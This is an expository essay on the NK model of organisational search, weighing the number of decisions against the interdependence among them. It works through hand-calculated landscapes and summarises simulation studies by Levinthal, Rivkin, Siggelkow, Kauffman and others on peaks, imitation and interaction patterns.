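# Interdependence or size: what makes organisational search hard

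## The NK model and what makes a search hard

In organisational search, a firm or other organisation looks for a good combination of choices when nobody can work out the best one in advance. How well one choice works usually depends on the others. Porter and Siggelkow (2008), in *Contextuality Within Activity Systems and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, describe the American retailer Urban Outfitters, which gives each shop its own design, changes the layout every two weeks, leaves much to the shop's manager and does not advertise in print or on radio or television. Customers stay longer in such shops and talk about them, so the firm can do without the advertising. A rival that copied only the lack of advertising would presumably lose customers.

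Finding a good combination of choices could be hard because there are so many combinations or because the choices are interdependent. An organisation with N yes-or-no decisions has 2^N configurations, where a configuration is one complete set of choices. Ten decisions give 1,024 configurations, twenty give more than a million, and a hundred give about 1.3 × 10^30, far more than anyone could try. Interdependence means that the right choice on one matter depends on the choices made on others. Without it, an organisation could settle its decisions one by one, however many there were.

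Most research on this question uses the NK model because it lets researchers set the number of decisions and the amount of interdependence separately. Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, devised the model in the 1980s to study how interactions among genes shape evolution. Levinthal's *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997) applied it to firms.

### How the model builds a landscape

N is the number of decisions, and K is the number of other decisions that affect the contribution of each one. Every decision contributes something to the organisation's performance. How much it contributes depends on the choice made there and on the choices made in the K decisions that affect it. With yes-or-no decisions, those K + 1 choices can combine in 2^(K+1) ways, and for each of them a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. These numbers form the decision's contribution table. The performance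 of a configuration is the average of its N contributions:

P = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, justify the random numbers by arguing that real interactions are too complex for anyone to know their particular effects. The model is meant to capture only the statistics of those effects.

A performance landscape (biologists say fitness landscape) assigns a performance value to every configuration. Two configurations are neighbours if they differ in a single decision. A local peak is a configuration that no single-decision change improves, and the global peak is the best configuration. In most of this literature, ruggedness means the number of local peaks. The searcher in the basic model knows nothing of the landscape beyond its neighbours. It searches uphill, which means it changes one decision at a time, keeps each change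 that improves performance, and stops at the first local peak it reaches.

K also determines how many numbers it takes to specify a landscape. With 32 decisions, the contribution tables hold 64 numbers when K = 0 and about 268 million when K = 22. Altenberg (1997), in *NK Fitness Landscapes*, put the storage needed for the larger tables at a gigabyte.

### A landscape worked by hand

Suppose a shop chain makes three decisions: range of goods (0 = narrow, 1 = broad), staff training (0 = basic, 1 = thorough) and delivery frequency (0 = weekly, 1 = daily). In this example K = 1, so one other decision affects each decision's contribution. Training affects what the range contributes, since a broad range needs staff who can explain it. Delivery frequency affects what training contributes, and the range affects what delivery frequency contributes. An influence matrix marks each cell where the column's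 decision affects the contribution of the row's decision. Every decision affects its own contribution, so the diagonal is always full.

| Contribution of | Range | Training | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | x | x | |
| Training | | x | x |
| Deliveries | x | | x |

Each contribution table then needs four numbers. The values below are hand-picked to give a landscape with two peaks.

| Own choice | Choice in the decision that affects it | Range contributes | Training contributes | Deliveries contribute |
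|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Three digits describe each configuration, in the order range, training, deliveries. In 101 the chain has a broad range, basic training and daily deliveries. The range contributes 0.2 (own choice 1, training 0), training contributes 0.7 (own choice 0, deliveries 1) and deliveries contribute 0.9 (own choice 1, range 1). The sum is 1.8 and the average is 0.60. The averages for the other seven configurations are calculated the same way.

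| Configuration | Range | Training | Deliveries | Performance | Better neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 | none: local peak |
| 001 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 000, 101 |
| 010 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 000, 011, 110 |
| 011 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 001, 111 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 000, 101, 110 |
| 101 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 111 |
| 110 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 111 |
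| 111 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | none: global peak |

A chain at 000 is stuck, because any single change lowers its performance from 0.60 to 0.50 or less, and even two changes at once bring no gain. It reaches 0.90 only if it changes all three decisions together. A chain that starts at 001 ends at 000 if it tries weekly deliveries first, but goes on to 111 if it tries a broad range first.

With a hundred decisions and K = 0, each contribution depends only on the choice made in that decision, so one of the two options is better whatever happens elsewhere. An organisation can start from any configuration, switch each decision once, and keep each switch that raises performance. After a hundred trials it has the best of the 2^100 configurations. From a random start, about half the switches are improvements, so it makes about fifty changes. The landscape has one peak, and every uphill path leads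 there. An organisation searching this way can therefore get stuck with three slightly interdependent decisions but not with a hundred independent ones.

Size alone is therefore not enough to make a search hard. Whether size makes a search harder once there is some interdependence depends on what "hard" means.

### Four measures of difficulty

Researchers measure how hard a search is by the number of local peaks, the chance that uphill search ends on the global peak, the average value of the peak it reaches, or the number of steps and trials it needs. All four are easy to calculate for the shop chain if it starts from a random configuration and tries single changes in random order. To see the effect of size, suppose an organisation has ninety decisions in thirty groups of three, with no interactions between groups. Such a problem is called decomposable. Each group has the same landscape as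 the shop chain, so K is still 1.

| | 3 decisions | 90 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 8 | about 1.2 × 10^27 |
| Local peaks | 2 | about 1.07 billion |
| Chance of ending on the global peak | 69% | about 1 in 76,000 |
| Average value of the peak reached | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average number of changes kept | 1.1 | 33 |

Any combination of the groups' peaks is a peak of the whole landscape, so there are 2^30 peaks. The search ends on the global peak only if it succeeds in all thirty groups, which has probability (11/16)^30. The larger problem is therefore far harder if difficulty is measured by the number of peaks or the chance of reaching the global one. It is no harder if difficulty is measured by performance, which is an average over the groups and has not changed. The number of steps has grown in proportion to the number of decisions. Real NK landscapes are less regular, but these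 measures diverge in them too.

The most common measure of difficulty is the number of local peaks. At K = 0 there is one. At K = N − 1, where every decision affects every other, a single change replaces all the contributions with new random numbers, so a configuration beats its N neighbours with probability 1/(N + 1) and the expected number of peaks is 2^N/(N + 1). For N = 16 that is 3,855. Kauffman and Weinberger found about 4,370 by sampling and could not explain the excess. Ochoa, Tomassini and colleagues (2008), in *A Study of NK Landscapes' Basins and Local Optima Networks*, later searched thirty such landscapes exhaustively and counted 3,868 on average, so the excess probably came from the sampling. Between the extremes, the number of peaks rises with both N and K. Ochoa and colleagues counted 33 at K = 2 and 178 at K = 4 when N was 16, and 50 and 330 when N was 18. Size therefore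 matters by this measure, but its effect is less clear when peaks are counted as a share of all configurations. At K = 2, about one configuration in 2,000 is a peak when N is 16, and only one in 5,200 when N is 18.

The chance of finding the best peak need not fall in proportion to the number of peaks, because higher peaks tend to be reached from more starting points. Ochoa and colleagues found a correlation above 0.8 between a peak's height and the logarithm of the number of configurations from which a searcher climbs to it. But the share of configurations that lead to the global peak still shrank quickly as K rose. Organisation researchers usually have this result in mind when they call interdependent problems hard, and *Search Heuristics Under Multiple Objectives* (2026), a paper on firms with several goals, treats it as the key insight of the literature. Rivkin and Siggelkow (2007), in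 *Patterned Interactions in Complex Systems*, measure the chance directly by placing one simulated firm on every configuration, letting them all climb, and counting how many reach the global peak.

Biologists have become wary of using the number of peaks as a stand-in for this chance. In a review of the theory, Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, conclude that ruggedness alone is generally a poor predictor of whether a search can reach high peaks. Their main example bears on size. Hold K fixed in an NK landscape and let N grow, and the probability that any uphill path joins two distant configurations falls to zero. In a fully random landscape, which has far more peaks, such paths to the high peaks very likely exist. The sparse interactions do the damage. They create small traps that stay in place whatever the other decisions are, much like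 the thirty copies above, and the more decisions there are the more of these traps a long path must get through. (That an uphill path exists does not mean that a searcher will take it, so this is still not quite the chance of success.)

The average value of the peak reached leads to a different answer. Kauffman and Weinberger simulated uphill searches on 100 landscapes for each pair of N and K. At K = 2 the average was 0.70 with 8 decisions and 0.71 with 96. At K = 0 it was about 0.66 at every size, even though the searcher always finds the global peak there. Peaks are higher at K = 2 because each contribution table has eight entries instead of two, and the largest of eight values tends to exceed the largest of two. A raw average is therefore a poor guide to search difficulty when K differs between landscapes, unless the height of the global peak is also known.

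When K grew along with N, so that every decision always affected every other, the average fell from 0.66 with 8 decisions to 0.58 with 96. Kauffman's name for this is the complexity catastrophe. It would be easy to blame size for it, but the formula that Altenberg reports for the average height of local peaks at large K is

½ + √(1/12) × √(2 ln(K + 1) / (K + 1))

and N does not appear in it. For K = 48 it gives about 0.61. The simulations gave 0.60 with 48 decisions and 0.61 with 96. As far as the height of the peaks goes, then, adding decisions does no harm unless they bring more interactions per decision with them.

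The length of the search grows with size and falls with interdependence. At K = 2, Kauffman and Weinberger's searchers took 4 steps on average with 8 decisions and 45 with 96. With 96 decisions, the average was 49 steps at K = 0 and only 5 when every decision affected every other. The short searches ended in poor solutions because the searcher got stuck almost at once. The step counts also exclude failed attempts. On a fully random landscape, the searcher keeps only about ln N changes but must try a number roughly proportional to N.

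A search can also be very long even when there are no local peaks to trap the searcher. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, describes landscapes with a single peak that can be reached from every configuration by an uphill path of fewer than N steps. A searcher who picks improvements at random on these landscapes should still expect a walk whose length grows faster than any power of N. Computer scientists built these cases to defeat search algorithms, and Srivastava and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether similar landscapes are common in nature. These cases do show that a landscape's number of peaks does not determine the length of a search.

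All four measures assume a fixed search rule. Vuculescu, Pedersen and colleagues (2020), in *Human search in a fitness landscape*, object that the landscape depends partly on that rule, because a searcher who may change two decisions at a time has different neighbours and so different local peaks. A searcher who could change everything at once would face only one peak on any landscape. They add that people in experiments change about two and a half decisions at a time on average. The convention of changing one decision at a time comes from genetics, where it makes good sense, and results for firms are based on it too.

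### Three meanings of "structure"

Writers who trace the difficulty of search to the structure of interdependence may have any of three things in mind.

One factor is the amount of interaction, which K measures. More interactions create more conflicting constraints, where a change that helps in one place hurts in another. In the shop chain, moving from weekly to daily deliveries at 000 raises the contribution of training from 0.6 to 0.7 but cuts that of deliveries from 0.5 to 0.1. Many social science studies instead use the ratio K/N as a single index of how rugged a landscape is. Vuculescu and colleagues think one number is not enough, because it cannot show, for instance, whether the interactions are arranged in a hierarchy.

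Another is the interaction pattern, meaning which decisions affect which, rather than how many interactions there are. Two influence matrices can have the same number of marks, but in one a few decisions affect everything, while in the other the marks sit in separate blocks. With 12 decisions and K = 2, Rivkin and Siggelkow count about 1.4 × 10^26 ways to place the marks. Most NK studies have a computer place them at random, as Kauffman did because he knew too little about genes. When he and Weinberger also tried letting each decision depend on its nearest neighbours in a row, the average height of the peaks hardly changed, but those are only two of very many patterns. Papers now routinely note that the pattern matters as well as the amount, even papers on other subjects such as *Understanding CEO-Employee compensation dynamics* (2026), which uses the NK model to simulate pay. The ninety-decision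 problem shows one reason the pattern matters. An organisation that knew its decisions fell into thirty separate groups could try all eight configurations of each group, 240 trials in all, and be sure of finding the global peak.

The remaining meaning of interdependence is the kind of interaction. Two activities are complements if more of one raises the marginal benefit of the other, and substitutes if more of one lowers it. In an example from Porter and Siggelkow, better quality control makes spending on after-sales service less worthwhile, because fewer faulty products reach the customer. Separately, an interaction may reverse the effect of a choice or only change its size. If thorough training adds a little with a narrow product range and a lot with a broad one, the two decisions interact, but training is the right choice either way, so the interaction does not leave a firm stuck with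 the wrong one.

In the shop chain the effect does reverse. With weekly deliveries, broadening the range lowers performance by 0.20 if training is basic and raises it by 0.20 if training is thorough. Thorough training likewise lowers performance with a narrow range and raises it with a broad one. Biologists call this mutual reversal reciprocal sign epistasis. A theorem shows that a landscape on which neighbours never tie can have more than one peak only if it contains such a reversal. The converse is false. Srivastava and colleagues report that, with many decisions, almost every pair can show this reversal on a landscape that still has a single peak. Knowing the type of every pairwise interaction is therefore not enough to determine how rugged the landscape is.

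Researchers using the NK model cannot control the kind of interdependence it generates. Its random numbers produce a mixture of complements, substitutes and reversals, so an average over a thousand landscapes combines the effects of all three. Rahmandad (2019), in *Interdependence, Complementarity, and Ruggedness of Performance Landscapes*, criticises the term "interdependency" as too unspecific for a similar reason, and notes that scholars disagree even about how complementarity affects ruggedness.

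The kind of interaction between two choices can also depend on a third. Porter and Siggelkow describe a clothing chain for which frequent ordering and frequent delivery are complements only if its tills report sales as they happen. Such an interaction requires K of at least 2 in the NK model, because with K = 1 each contribution depends on just two decisions. An experiment that raises K therefore adds interactions and also allows new kinds of them.

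## Levinthal's simulated firms: more interdependence, then more decisions

In *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, Levinthal let 100 simulated firms search a landscape of ten decisions, with K at 0, 1 and 5, and tracked how many different configurations were still in use. All the firms faced the same landscape and each started from a random configuration, so any lasting difference between them came from where they started and the order in which they happened to try things.

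The firms could search in two ways. Local search is uphill search, one decision at a time. In a long jump, a firm compares its own configuration with one from anywhere on the landscape and moves if the other is better, so it may change many decisions at once. Bisilkas (2010), in a paper also called *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, repeated the experiment on 100 landscapes for each K and got curves very close to Levinthal's. These are the averages from the repeat, once the firms had stopped moving:

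| | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations left, local search | 1 | 4.5 | 25.1 |
| Configurations left, long jumps | 1.5 | 2.7 | 13.2 |
| Decisions on which two firms differ, local search | 0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Decisions on which two firms differ, long jumps | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.7 |

With local search and no interactions, all 100 firms end on the same configuration. With one interaction per decision they end on four or five configurations, and with five (K = 5) on about 25. Two random configurations of ten decisions differ in five of them on average, so at K = 5 the firms end about as far apart as they began. Levinthal concluded that a firm's form at its founding has a lasting effect wherever the landscape has several peaks, because the starting point influences which peak the firm finds.

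Long jumps bring the firms closer together because a firm on a low peak can leave it. But successful jumps soon become rare. A successful jump is equally likely to land on any of the better configurations, so on average it halves the share that are better still, and the next success takes about twice as long. With ten decisions there are only 1,024 configurations, and a firm that keeps jumping will eventually find the best ones. With 48 decisions there are 2.8 × 10^14. At K = 2, the best of a thousand random draws would score about 0.63, while Kauffman and Weinberger's uphill searchers reached about 0.70 at every size they tried. Long jumps therefore work well in Levinthal's model partly because N is small.

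The number of surviving configurations is also an imperfect sign of interdependence. Bisilkas then added competition, so that a firm earned less the more its configuration resembled its rivals'. Where customers rewarded even tiny differences, the 100 firms settled on 88 configurations at K = 0, 88 at K = 1 and 74 at K = 5. Someone who saw only that firms in an industry differ could not tell whether they were stuck on separate peaks or avoiding each other's configurations.

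Levinthal's firms also face selection, which affects how they end up spread over the peaks. Selection acts on current performance, and Levinthal and Posen (2007) found in *Myopia of Selection* that it can eliminate firms with better long-run prospects.

### When the environment changes

Levinthal also changed the landscape after the firms had adapted to it. Tightly coupled firms (those with a high K) then failed at high rates. The survivors had usually managed a reorientation, his term for changing many parts of the organisation at once. Among loosely coupled firms, survival was not linked to successful reorientation.

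The contribution tables show why. Suppose a change in the market replaces the numbers in one decision's table. At K = 0 that table has two entries, so the firm has at most one decision to reverse and needs to try the alternative only once. At K = 5 the contribution depends on six decisions, and the table has 64 entries. Any of the six may now be worth changing, but each also affects about five other contributions, which the firm's old choices already suited. The firm may find that its old peak has gone and that the nearest new one is poor. Once there, it cannot improve by changing one decision at a time, so its survival may depend on a successful jump. A loosely coupled firm can recover by small steps, without a jump.

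This result is about interdependence, since Levinthal compared firms with the same number of decisions.

### Why interdependent strategies are hard to copy

A firm that cannot find a good configuration might copy one. In *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, Rivkin (2000) asked why some winning strategies stay unmatched even though anyone can study them. His model leaves out the usual explanations, such as scarce resources or threats of retaliation, so only the number of elements in a strategy and the interactions among them can hinder a copier.

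Rivkin considers three things a would-be copier could do. It could try to calculate the best strategy, but no known method can do that in a reasonable time when the problem is large and its parts interact. It could search uphill by itself, but it would soon get stuck on a low peak. Or it could imitate the leader's whole strategy, but small errors would greatly reduce its performance.

A rough calculation shows where the penalties come from. Suppose a rival copies each decision correctly with probability 0.95. A decision's contribution to the leader's performance carries over only if the rival correctly copies that decision and all K decisions that affect it, which has probability 0.95^(K+1). Otherwise the rival gets an unrelated random contribution that averages about 0.5. On average, the rival therefore keeps about 95% of the leader's advantage over a random configuration when K = 0, 74%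 when K = 5 and 57% when K = 10.

Adding decisions (raising N) does not change the share of the advantage that a careless copier keeps, provided that K stays the same. It does lower the chance of a perfect copy, which is 0.95^N, or 54% with 12 decisions and 9% with 48. Size is therefore a serious obstacle for a rival that needs an exact copy, but much less of one for a rival satisfied with most of the leader's performance.

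The rival can also keep searching from its flawed copy. At K = 0 it will repair every error. At high K, some changes that improve the copy lead away from the leader's peak towards a lower one.

Firms also copy themselves, for instance when a chain opens a new branch. Rivkin (2001), in *Reproducing knowledge*, finds that a firm replicating its own strategy has the greatest advantage over an imitating rival when the strategy is moderately complex, because both can copy a simple strategy and both struggle to copy a highly intricate one. The same arithmetic gives this pattern if the firm knows its own strategy better than the rival does. Suppose the firm copies each decision correctly with probability 0.95 and the rival with probability 0.8. At K = 0 they keep 95% and 80% of the strategy's advantage. At K = 7 they keep 66% and 17%, and at K = 47 only 9% and practically nothing.

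### What a fixed number of decisions can show

Levinthal's firms face the same number of configurations at every K, so the rise from one surviving configuration to 25 cannot come from a larger number of possibilities. This is a strong design for showing that interdependence alone can make a search hard.

The experiment cannot show the effect of adding decisions, because N never changes. It also leaves open whether K = 5 should be read as a count or a proportion. In a ten-decision firm, a decision with K = 5 depends on five of the nine others, or more than half. A firm with a hundred decisions could match the count, with K = 5, or the proportion, with K = 55. Nothing in the experiment favours either choice, and the two produce very different landscapes.

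Rivkin's model has separate settings for the number of decisions and the interactions among them. His argument about calculation is partly about size, since it concerns how computing time grows with the problem. But in his conclusions he uses "complexity" to cover both size and interactions. To separate their effects, one has to hold the interactions fixed and add decisions.

### More decisions, more peaks

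How fast the number of peaks grows with N depends on how the interactions change as N increases. Three cases are simple enough to calculate.

With no interactions there is always one peak, and with every decision linked to every other the expected number is 2^N/(N + 1), or about 315 for 12 decisions. The third case is a decomposable problem, split into blocks of three decisions, where each decision affects only the other two in its block (K = 2). Each block has eight configurations, of which 8/4 = 2 are peaks on average. As in the ninety-decision problem, any combination of block peaks is a peak of the whole problem, so the expected number of peaks is 2^(N/3).

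| | N = 12 | N = 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 4,096 | 2.8 × 10^14 |
| Peaks with no interactions (K = 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Peaks with blocks of three (K = 2) | 16 | 65,536 |
| Peaks with everything linked (K = N − 1) | 315 | 5.7 × 10^12 |

The middle case follows a general law. Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017), in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes*, write the expected number of peaks on a large landscape as growing like

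(2λ)^N

where λ lies between ½ and 1 and depends on K and on the interaction pattern. It also depends somewhat on the distribution that supplies the random numbers. The factor λ^N is the probability that a random configuration is a peak. For separate blocks of K + 1 decisions, the distribution makes no difference and the growth factor has a simple form:

2λ = 2 / (K + 2)^(1/(K+1))

Each extra decision multiplies the number of peaks by a factor that depends on K. The factor is 1 at K = 0, so extra decisions add no peaks. It is 1.26 at K = 2, 1.45 at K = 5 and 1.84 at K = 47. At K = 2, ten more decisions multiply the number of peaks by about ten.

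The formula is also fairly accurate for landscapes without separate blocks. In Ochoa and colleagues' counts, the number of peaks grew by a factor of 1.23 per added decision at K = 2 and 1.36 at K = 4, between 16 and 18 decisions. The block formula gives 1.26 and 1.40.

At a fixed K above zero, the number of peaks normally grows exponentially as decisions are added. An exception is a pattern in which all the interactions run through the same two decisions. Once those two are settled, every other decision has a single best choice, so there are at most four peaks, whatever the value of N.

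The number of configurations grows even faster. With blocks of three, one configuration in 256 is a peak when N is 12, and one in 4.3 billion when N is 48. A firm that starts at random in the larger problem is therefore far less likely to be stuck at the start. It will usually make many improvements before it stops, and there are far more peaks where it might stop.

### The same search as a failure and as a success

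Whether this growth in peaks makes the search harder depends on what the organisation needs. If each block of three has two peaks, an uphill search might end on the better one with probability 0.7, close to the shop chain's 69%. As in the ninety-decision problem, the search reaches the global peak only if it ends on the better peak in every block. With N decisions, the probability of that is 0.7^(N/3), which is 24% for 12 decisions and 0.3% for 48. An organisation that could start again from a new random configuration after each failure would need about four searches on average for 12 decisions and 300 for 48.

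Hwang and colleagues also show that, for a large class of patterns in which the interactions stay local, the probability that an uphill path crosses the whole landscape falls exponentially with the number of decisions, N.

Average performance is again the same at both sizes, because the search solves 70% of its blocks on average, but individual results become more predictable as N grows. The standard deviation of the share of blocks solved is 23 percentage points with four blocks and 11 with sixteen, so the larger problem has fewer very bad outcomes and fewer perfect ones.

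If Levinthal's experiment were run on these two problems, two firms would end on the same peak of a block with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. They would agree on all four blocks of the small problem 11% of the time, but on all sixteen blocks of the large one only about once in 6,000 times. In the small problem, 100 firms could end in at most 16 configurations. In the large problem, nearly all 100 would end in different ones, yet their performance would vary less. Raising N at a constant K can therefore produce the diversity that Levinthal produced by raising K.

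Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) sum up Levinthal's result by saying that local adaptation drives firms to the closest peak, which "may be very far from optimality". In the block example, this is true of the firm's choices. Two peaks of a block differ in at least two decisions, so a typical firm in the 48-decision problem has at least nine or ten decisions set differently from the global peak. But its performance is no further from the best possible than that of a firm with 12 decisions.

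The blocks are a special case, and a real organisation's decisions rarely separate so cleanly. However, Kauffman and Weinberger found the steady average of about 0.70 at K = 2 on landscapes without blocks.

Which of the two measures matters depends on the market. If only the very best design sells, a firm needs to reach the global peak or come close to it, and more decisions make that very unlikely. But its rivals face the same odds. Of 100 firms searching the 48-decision problem, most likely none would solve all sixteen blocks, and the winner would probably have solved fifteen. A firm that earns in proportion to its performance has much less reason to care about the number of decisions.

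### The complexity catastrophe

Performance does fall with size if the interactions grow too, an effect Kauffman called the complexity catastrophe. Kauffman and Levin (1987) reported in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes* that, in a wide class of systems, the peaks a search can reach fall towards the average of all configurations as the systems become more complex.

The cause is that interactions create conflicting constraints, which Kauffman and Levin illustrate with an example from the physics of magnets. Four yes-or-no decisions can be arranged in a ring, so that each has two neighbours. If three of the neighbouring pairs work best when their choices match and the fourth works best when they differ, no configuration satisfies all four pairs. The more contributions a choice affects, the more such conflicts arise, and the less that choice can improve any one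 contribution.

The decline is easy to derive for a fully linked landscape, where K + 1 = N. Each configuration has its own set of N random numbers, and its performance is their average. When N is large, these averages lie close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of √(1/12)/√N, so the landscape gets flatter as N grows. A local peak has to beat only its N neighbours, so it is about as good as the best of N random draws, which lies roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. Combining these results gives Altenberg's formula for the average height of local peaks in this case. The height is 0.59 for a hundred decisions, 0.53 for a thousand and 0.51 for ten thousand, so with many decisions a peak is hardly better than a configuration picked at random.

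Good configurations still exist on these landscapes. The global peak is the best of 2^N draws, and the number of draws grows fast enough to make up for their narrowing spread. The peak's height levels off at about 0.815, but the performance that an uphill search can reach falls, so the gap between the best configuration and the one a firm finds keeps widening.

Kauffman and Levin describe another limit, which comes from errors. If mutations arrive at a fixed rate while the system grows more complex, selection often can no longer bring a population to peaks it could otherwise have reached. Something similar might happen in a firm where staff turnover undoes good choices faster than anyone can restore them.

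### Fixed K or fixed K/N

The catastrophe occurs even when each decision depends on only half of the others, so that K/N stays at one half. Altenberg's formula then gives an average fitness for local optima of 0.61 with a hundred decisions, 0.55 with a thousand and 0.52 with ten thousand. With any other fixed proportion, fitness falls toward the same limit, though faster or slower, because K grows without limit. If K stays fixed, there is no such decline.

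The number of peaks depends on the same choice. A problem with 12 decisions in four blocks of three has 16 peaks on average. Adding twelve more blocks of three brings it to 48 decisions and an average of 65,536 peaks. Enlarging each of the four original blocks to twelve decisions also brings it to 48, and keeps the proportion of linked decisions roughly the same, but each block then has 315 peaks on average and the whole problem has about 9.9 billion.

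The ratio K/N, the usual index of ruggedness in social science, does measure something, namely how alike neighbouring configurations are. A single change replaces K + 1 of the N contributions and leaves the others alone, so the correlation between the performance of two neighbours is

1 − (K + 1)/N

Hwang and colleagues note that this correlation does not depend on the interaction pattern, as long as every decision has the same K. Levinthal's landscapes with N = 10 and K = 5 have a correlation of 0.4. With a hundred decisions and the same K, the correlation is 0.94, so each step changes performance only a little, but the landscape has vastly more peaks. Raising K to 59 brings the correlation back to 0.4, but the average peak height is then only about 0.61. Two landscapes with the same ratio can therefore differ in both the number and the height of their peaks, so a study that reports only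 K/N leaves out information readers need.

Whether K or K/N stays constant as an organisation grows depends on the organisation and cannot be derived from the model. A retailer that adds a product line with its own suppliers and staff adds something like a new block. A retailer that puts all its shops on one computer system adds interactions to decisions it had already made. The block calculations suggest that the new product line will do little harm to average performance, but that the shared system may harm it considerably.

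### How recent simulations treat size

Simulations of firms have grown since 1997, but most still fix the number of decisions (N) and vary the interdependence among them (K). *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) also uses 100 firms, with 48 decisions, five levels of interdependence and 400 rounds of search. The firms first improve by changing one decision at a time and may learn from others once they are stuck. The 2.8 × 10^14 possible configurations are too many to check for the global peak, so one of the main outcomes is the best configuration that any firm discovers.

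In Almirall and Tucci's model, making the firms more alike at the start lowers the best discovery about thirteen times as much as having them learn from random firms instead of top performers. Diversity also mattered more than whom the firms learned from when Almirall and Tucci repeated the comparison with 32 and 64 decisions. Such papers usually vary N, the number of decisions, to see whether the ranking of the factors holds. This check makes the main result more credible, but it does not measure how size affects the search.

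Almirall and Tucci's simulation of a changing environment does contain an effect that N helps to explain. Halfway through, they replace some or all of the contribution tables. A complete replacement leaves 98 to 100% of the firms off their old peaks, which is about what chance alone would give. A firm's old configuration has no relation to the new landscape, and when N is 48 only one configuration in 49 is a peak, even if every decision is linked to every other. With fewer interactions, peaks are rarer still. In a ten-decision model, as many as one firm in eleven could be on a new peak by chance.

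*From Individual to Social Imitation* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026), a companion paper, examines size separately. It compares two ways for a stuck firm to find ideas. The firm can take pieces of the configurations of a few successful rivals, or it can draw on a shared catalogue of practices that recur among many good performers, as a consultancy or professional association might compile. In both cases the firm tests a piece against its own configuration before adopting it. The effect of size is large at first and then levels off. Taking pieces directly from rivals was the best method in 31% of landscapes at the smallest size, but in only 8%, 6% and 8% at the next three.

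Almirall and Tucci's explanation is that a rival can supply only the choices it has made, and a larger problem has more places where a firm may need a different one. As a rough check using the blocks of three, suppose each rival has solved any given block with probability 0.7. Three rivals between them then hold the best solution to every block 90% of the time when there are four blocks, and 65% of the time when there are sixteen. With five rivals, these figures rise to 99% and 96%. A firm whose problem becomes four times as large therefore needs to do little more than watch two more rivals, provided it knows where one block ends and the next begins.

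## Ten patterns with the same number of interactions

Rivkin and Siggelkow think that placing interactions at random, as most NK studies do, is hard to justify for organisations, because firms and engineers have mapped their own decisions and the maps show clear patterns. They therefore held the numbers of decisions and interactions fixed and changed only how the interactions were arranged.

Every problem in Rivkin and Siggelkow's simulations has 12 decisions, so the influence matrix has 12 marks on its diagonal and 12 × K elsewhere. The marks off the diagonal are the interactions, and there are 24 of them at K = 2. K is an average, because in some patterns a few contributions depend on many other decisions and the rest on none. For each pattern, Rivkin and Siggelkow counted the peaks on 200 landscapes and used 50 landscapes to measure the share of uphill searches that reach the global peak.

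| Pattern | Arrangement | Peaks, K = 2 | Peaks, K = 5 | Searches that reach the global peak, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | A few decisions affect all the others | 3.4 | 18.8 | 56.4% |
| Hierarchical | Decisions have ranks, and the top few affect everything below them | 4.9 | 64.3 | 42.2% |
| Power-law | Most decisions affect few others, and a handful affect many | 10.5 | 56.3 | 35.1% |
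| Random | Each contribution depends on K other decisions picked at random | 10.7 | 60.8 | 29.4% |
| Preferential attachment | Decisions that already affect many others tend to gain more | 12.8 | 57.7 | 27.5% |
| Local | Decisions sit in a ring, and each contribution depends on the nearest neighbours | 14.0 | 71.7 | 24.2% |
| Block-diagonal | Decisions form separate groups | 14.9 | 82.9 | 28.9% |
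| Diagonal | Decisions have ranks, and each may affect any below it | 20.1 | 114.4 | 19.8% |
| Dependent | A few contributions depend on all the decisions | 129.0 | 242.0 | 3.3% |

The tenth pattern, called small-world, starts from the local one and moves some of the marks to random places in their rows. The number of peaks falls steadily as more marks move, but the full change from local to random lowers it by only 11 to 24%, depending on K.

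These figures come from the working-paper version of the study. They are consistent with the published abstract, in which Rivkin and Siggelkow report that the pattern alone can change the number of peaks by "more than an order of magnitude", and with their online appendix, *Electronic Companion* (2007), where the centralised and dependent patterns are again the two extremes. The block-diagonal counts are close to the expected numbers of peaks for equal blocks, 16 at K = 2 and 84 at K = 5.

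The arrangement of the interactions can matter more than their number. The dependent pattern has more peaks at K = 2 than the random pattern has at K = 6 (129 against 88), and the centralised pattern has fewer at K = 6 than the random one has at K = 4 (32 against 40). But most of the spread comes from the centralised, hierarchical and dependent patterns. Among the other seven, the counts at K = 2 differ by about a factor of two (10.5 to 20.1), whereas raising K from 2 to 4 in the random pattern multiplies the count by almost four. More interactions meant more peaks under every pattern, so earlier findings about K, such as Levinthal's, still hold as long as the pattern stays the same.

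### A few decisions that affect everything

In the centralised matrix at K = 2, two decisions affect all the others and a third affects two. The remaining nine, which Rivkin and Siggelkow call uninfluential, affect only their own contributions. A retailer might have this structure if its price level, shop format and locations shaped everything else it did.

Once the three core decisions are fixed, each of the other nine has a single best choice, as in the earlier case where all the interactions run through two decisions. Each of the eight core settings therefore has a single best point, so there can be at most eight peaks. The average number of peaks is only 3.4 because some of these points are lower than a neighbouring point with a different core.

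A firm that knew which three decisions were the core ones could be sure of finding the global peak in 72 trials. For each of the eight core settings, it would try switching each of the nine remaining decisions once. With 48 decisions and the same three core decisions, it would need 360 trials, although the number of configurations grows from 4,096 to 2.8 × 10^14. Under this pattern, the number of trials grows only in proportion to the number of non-core decisions.

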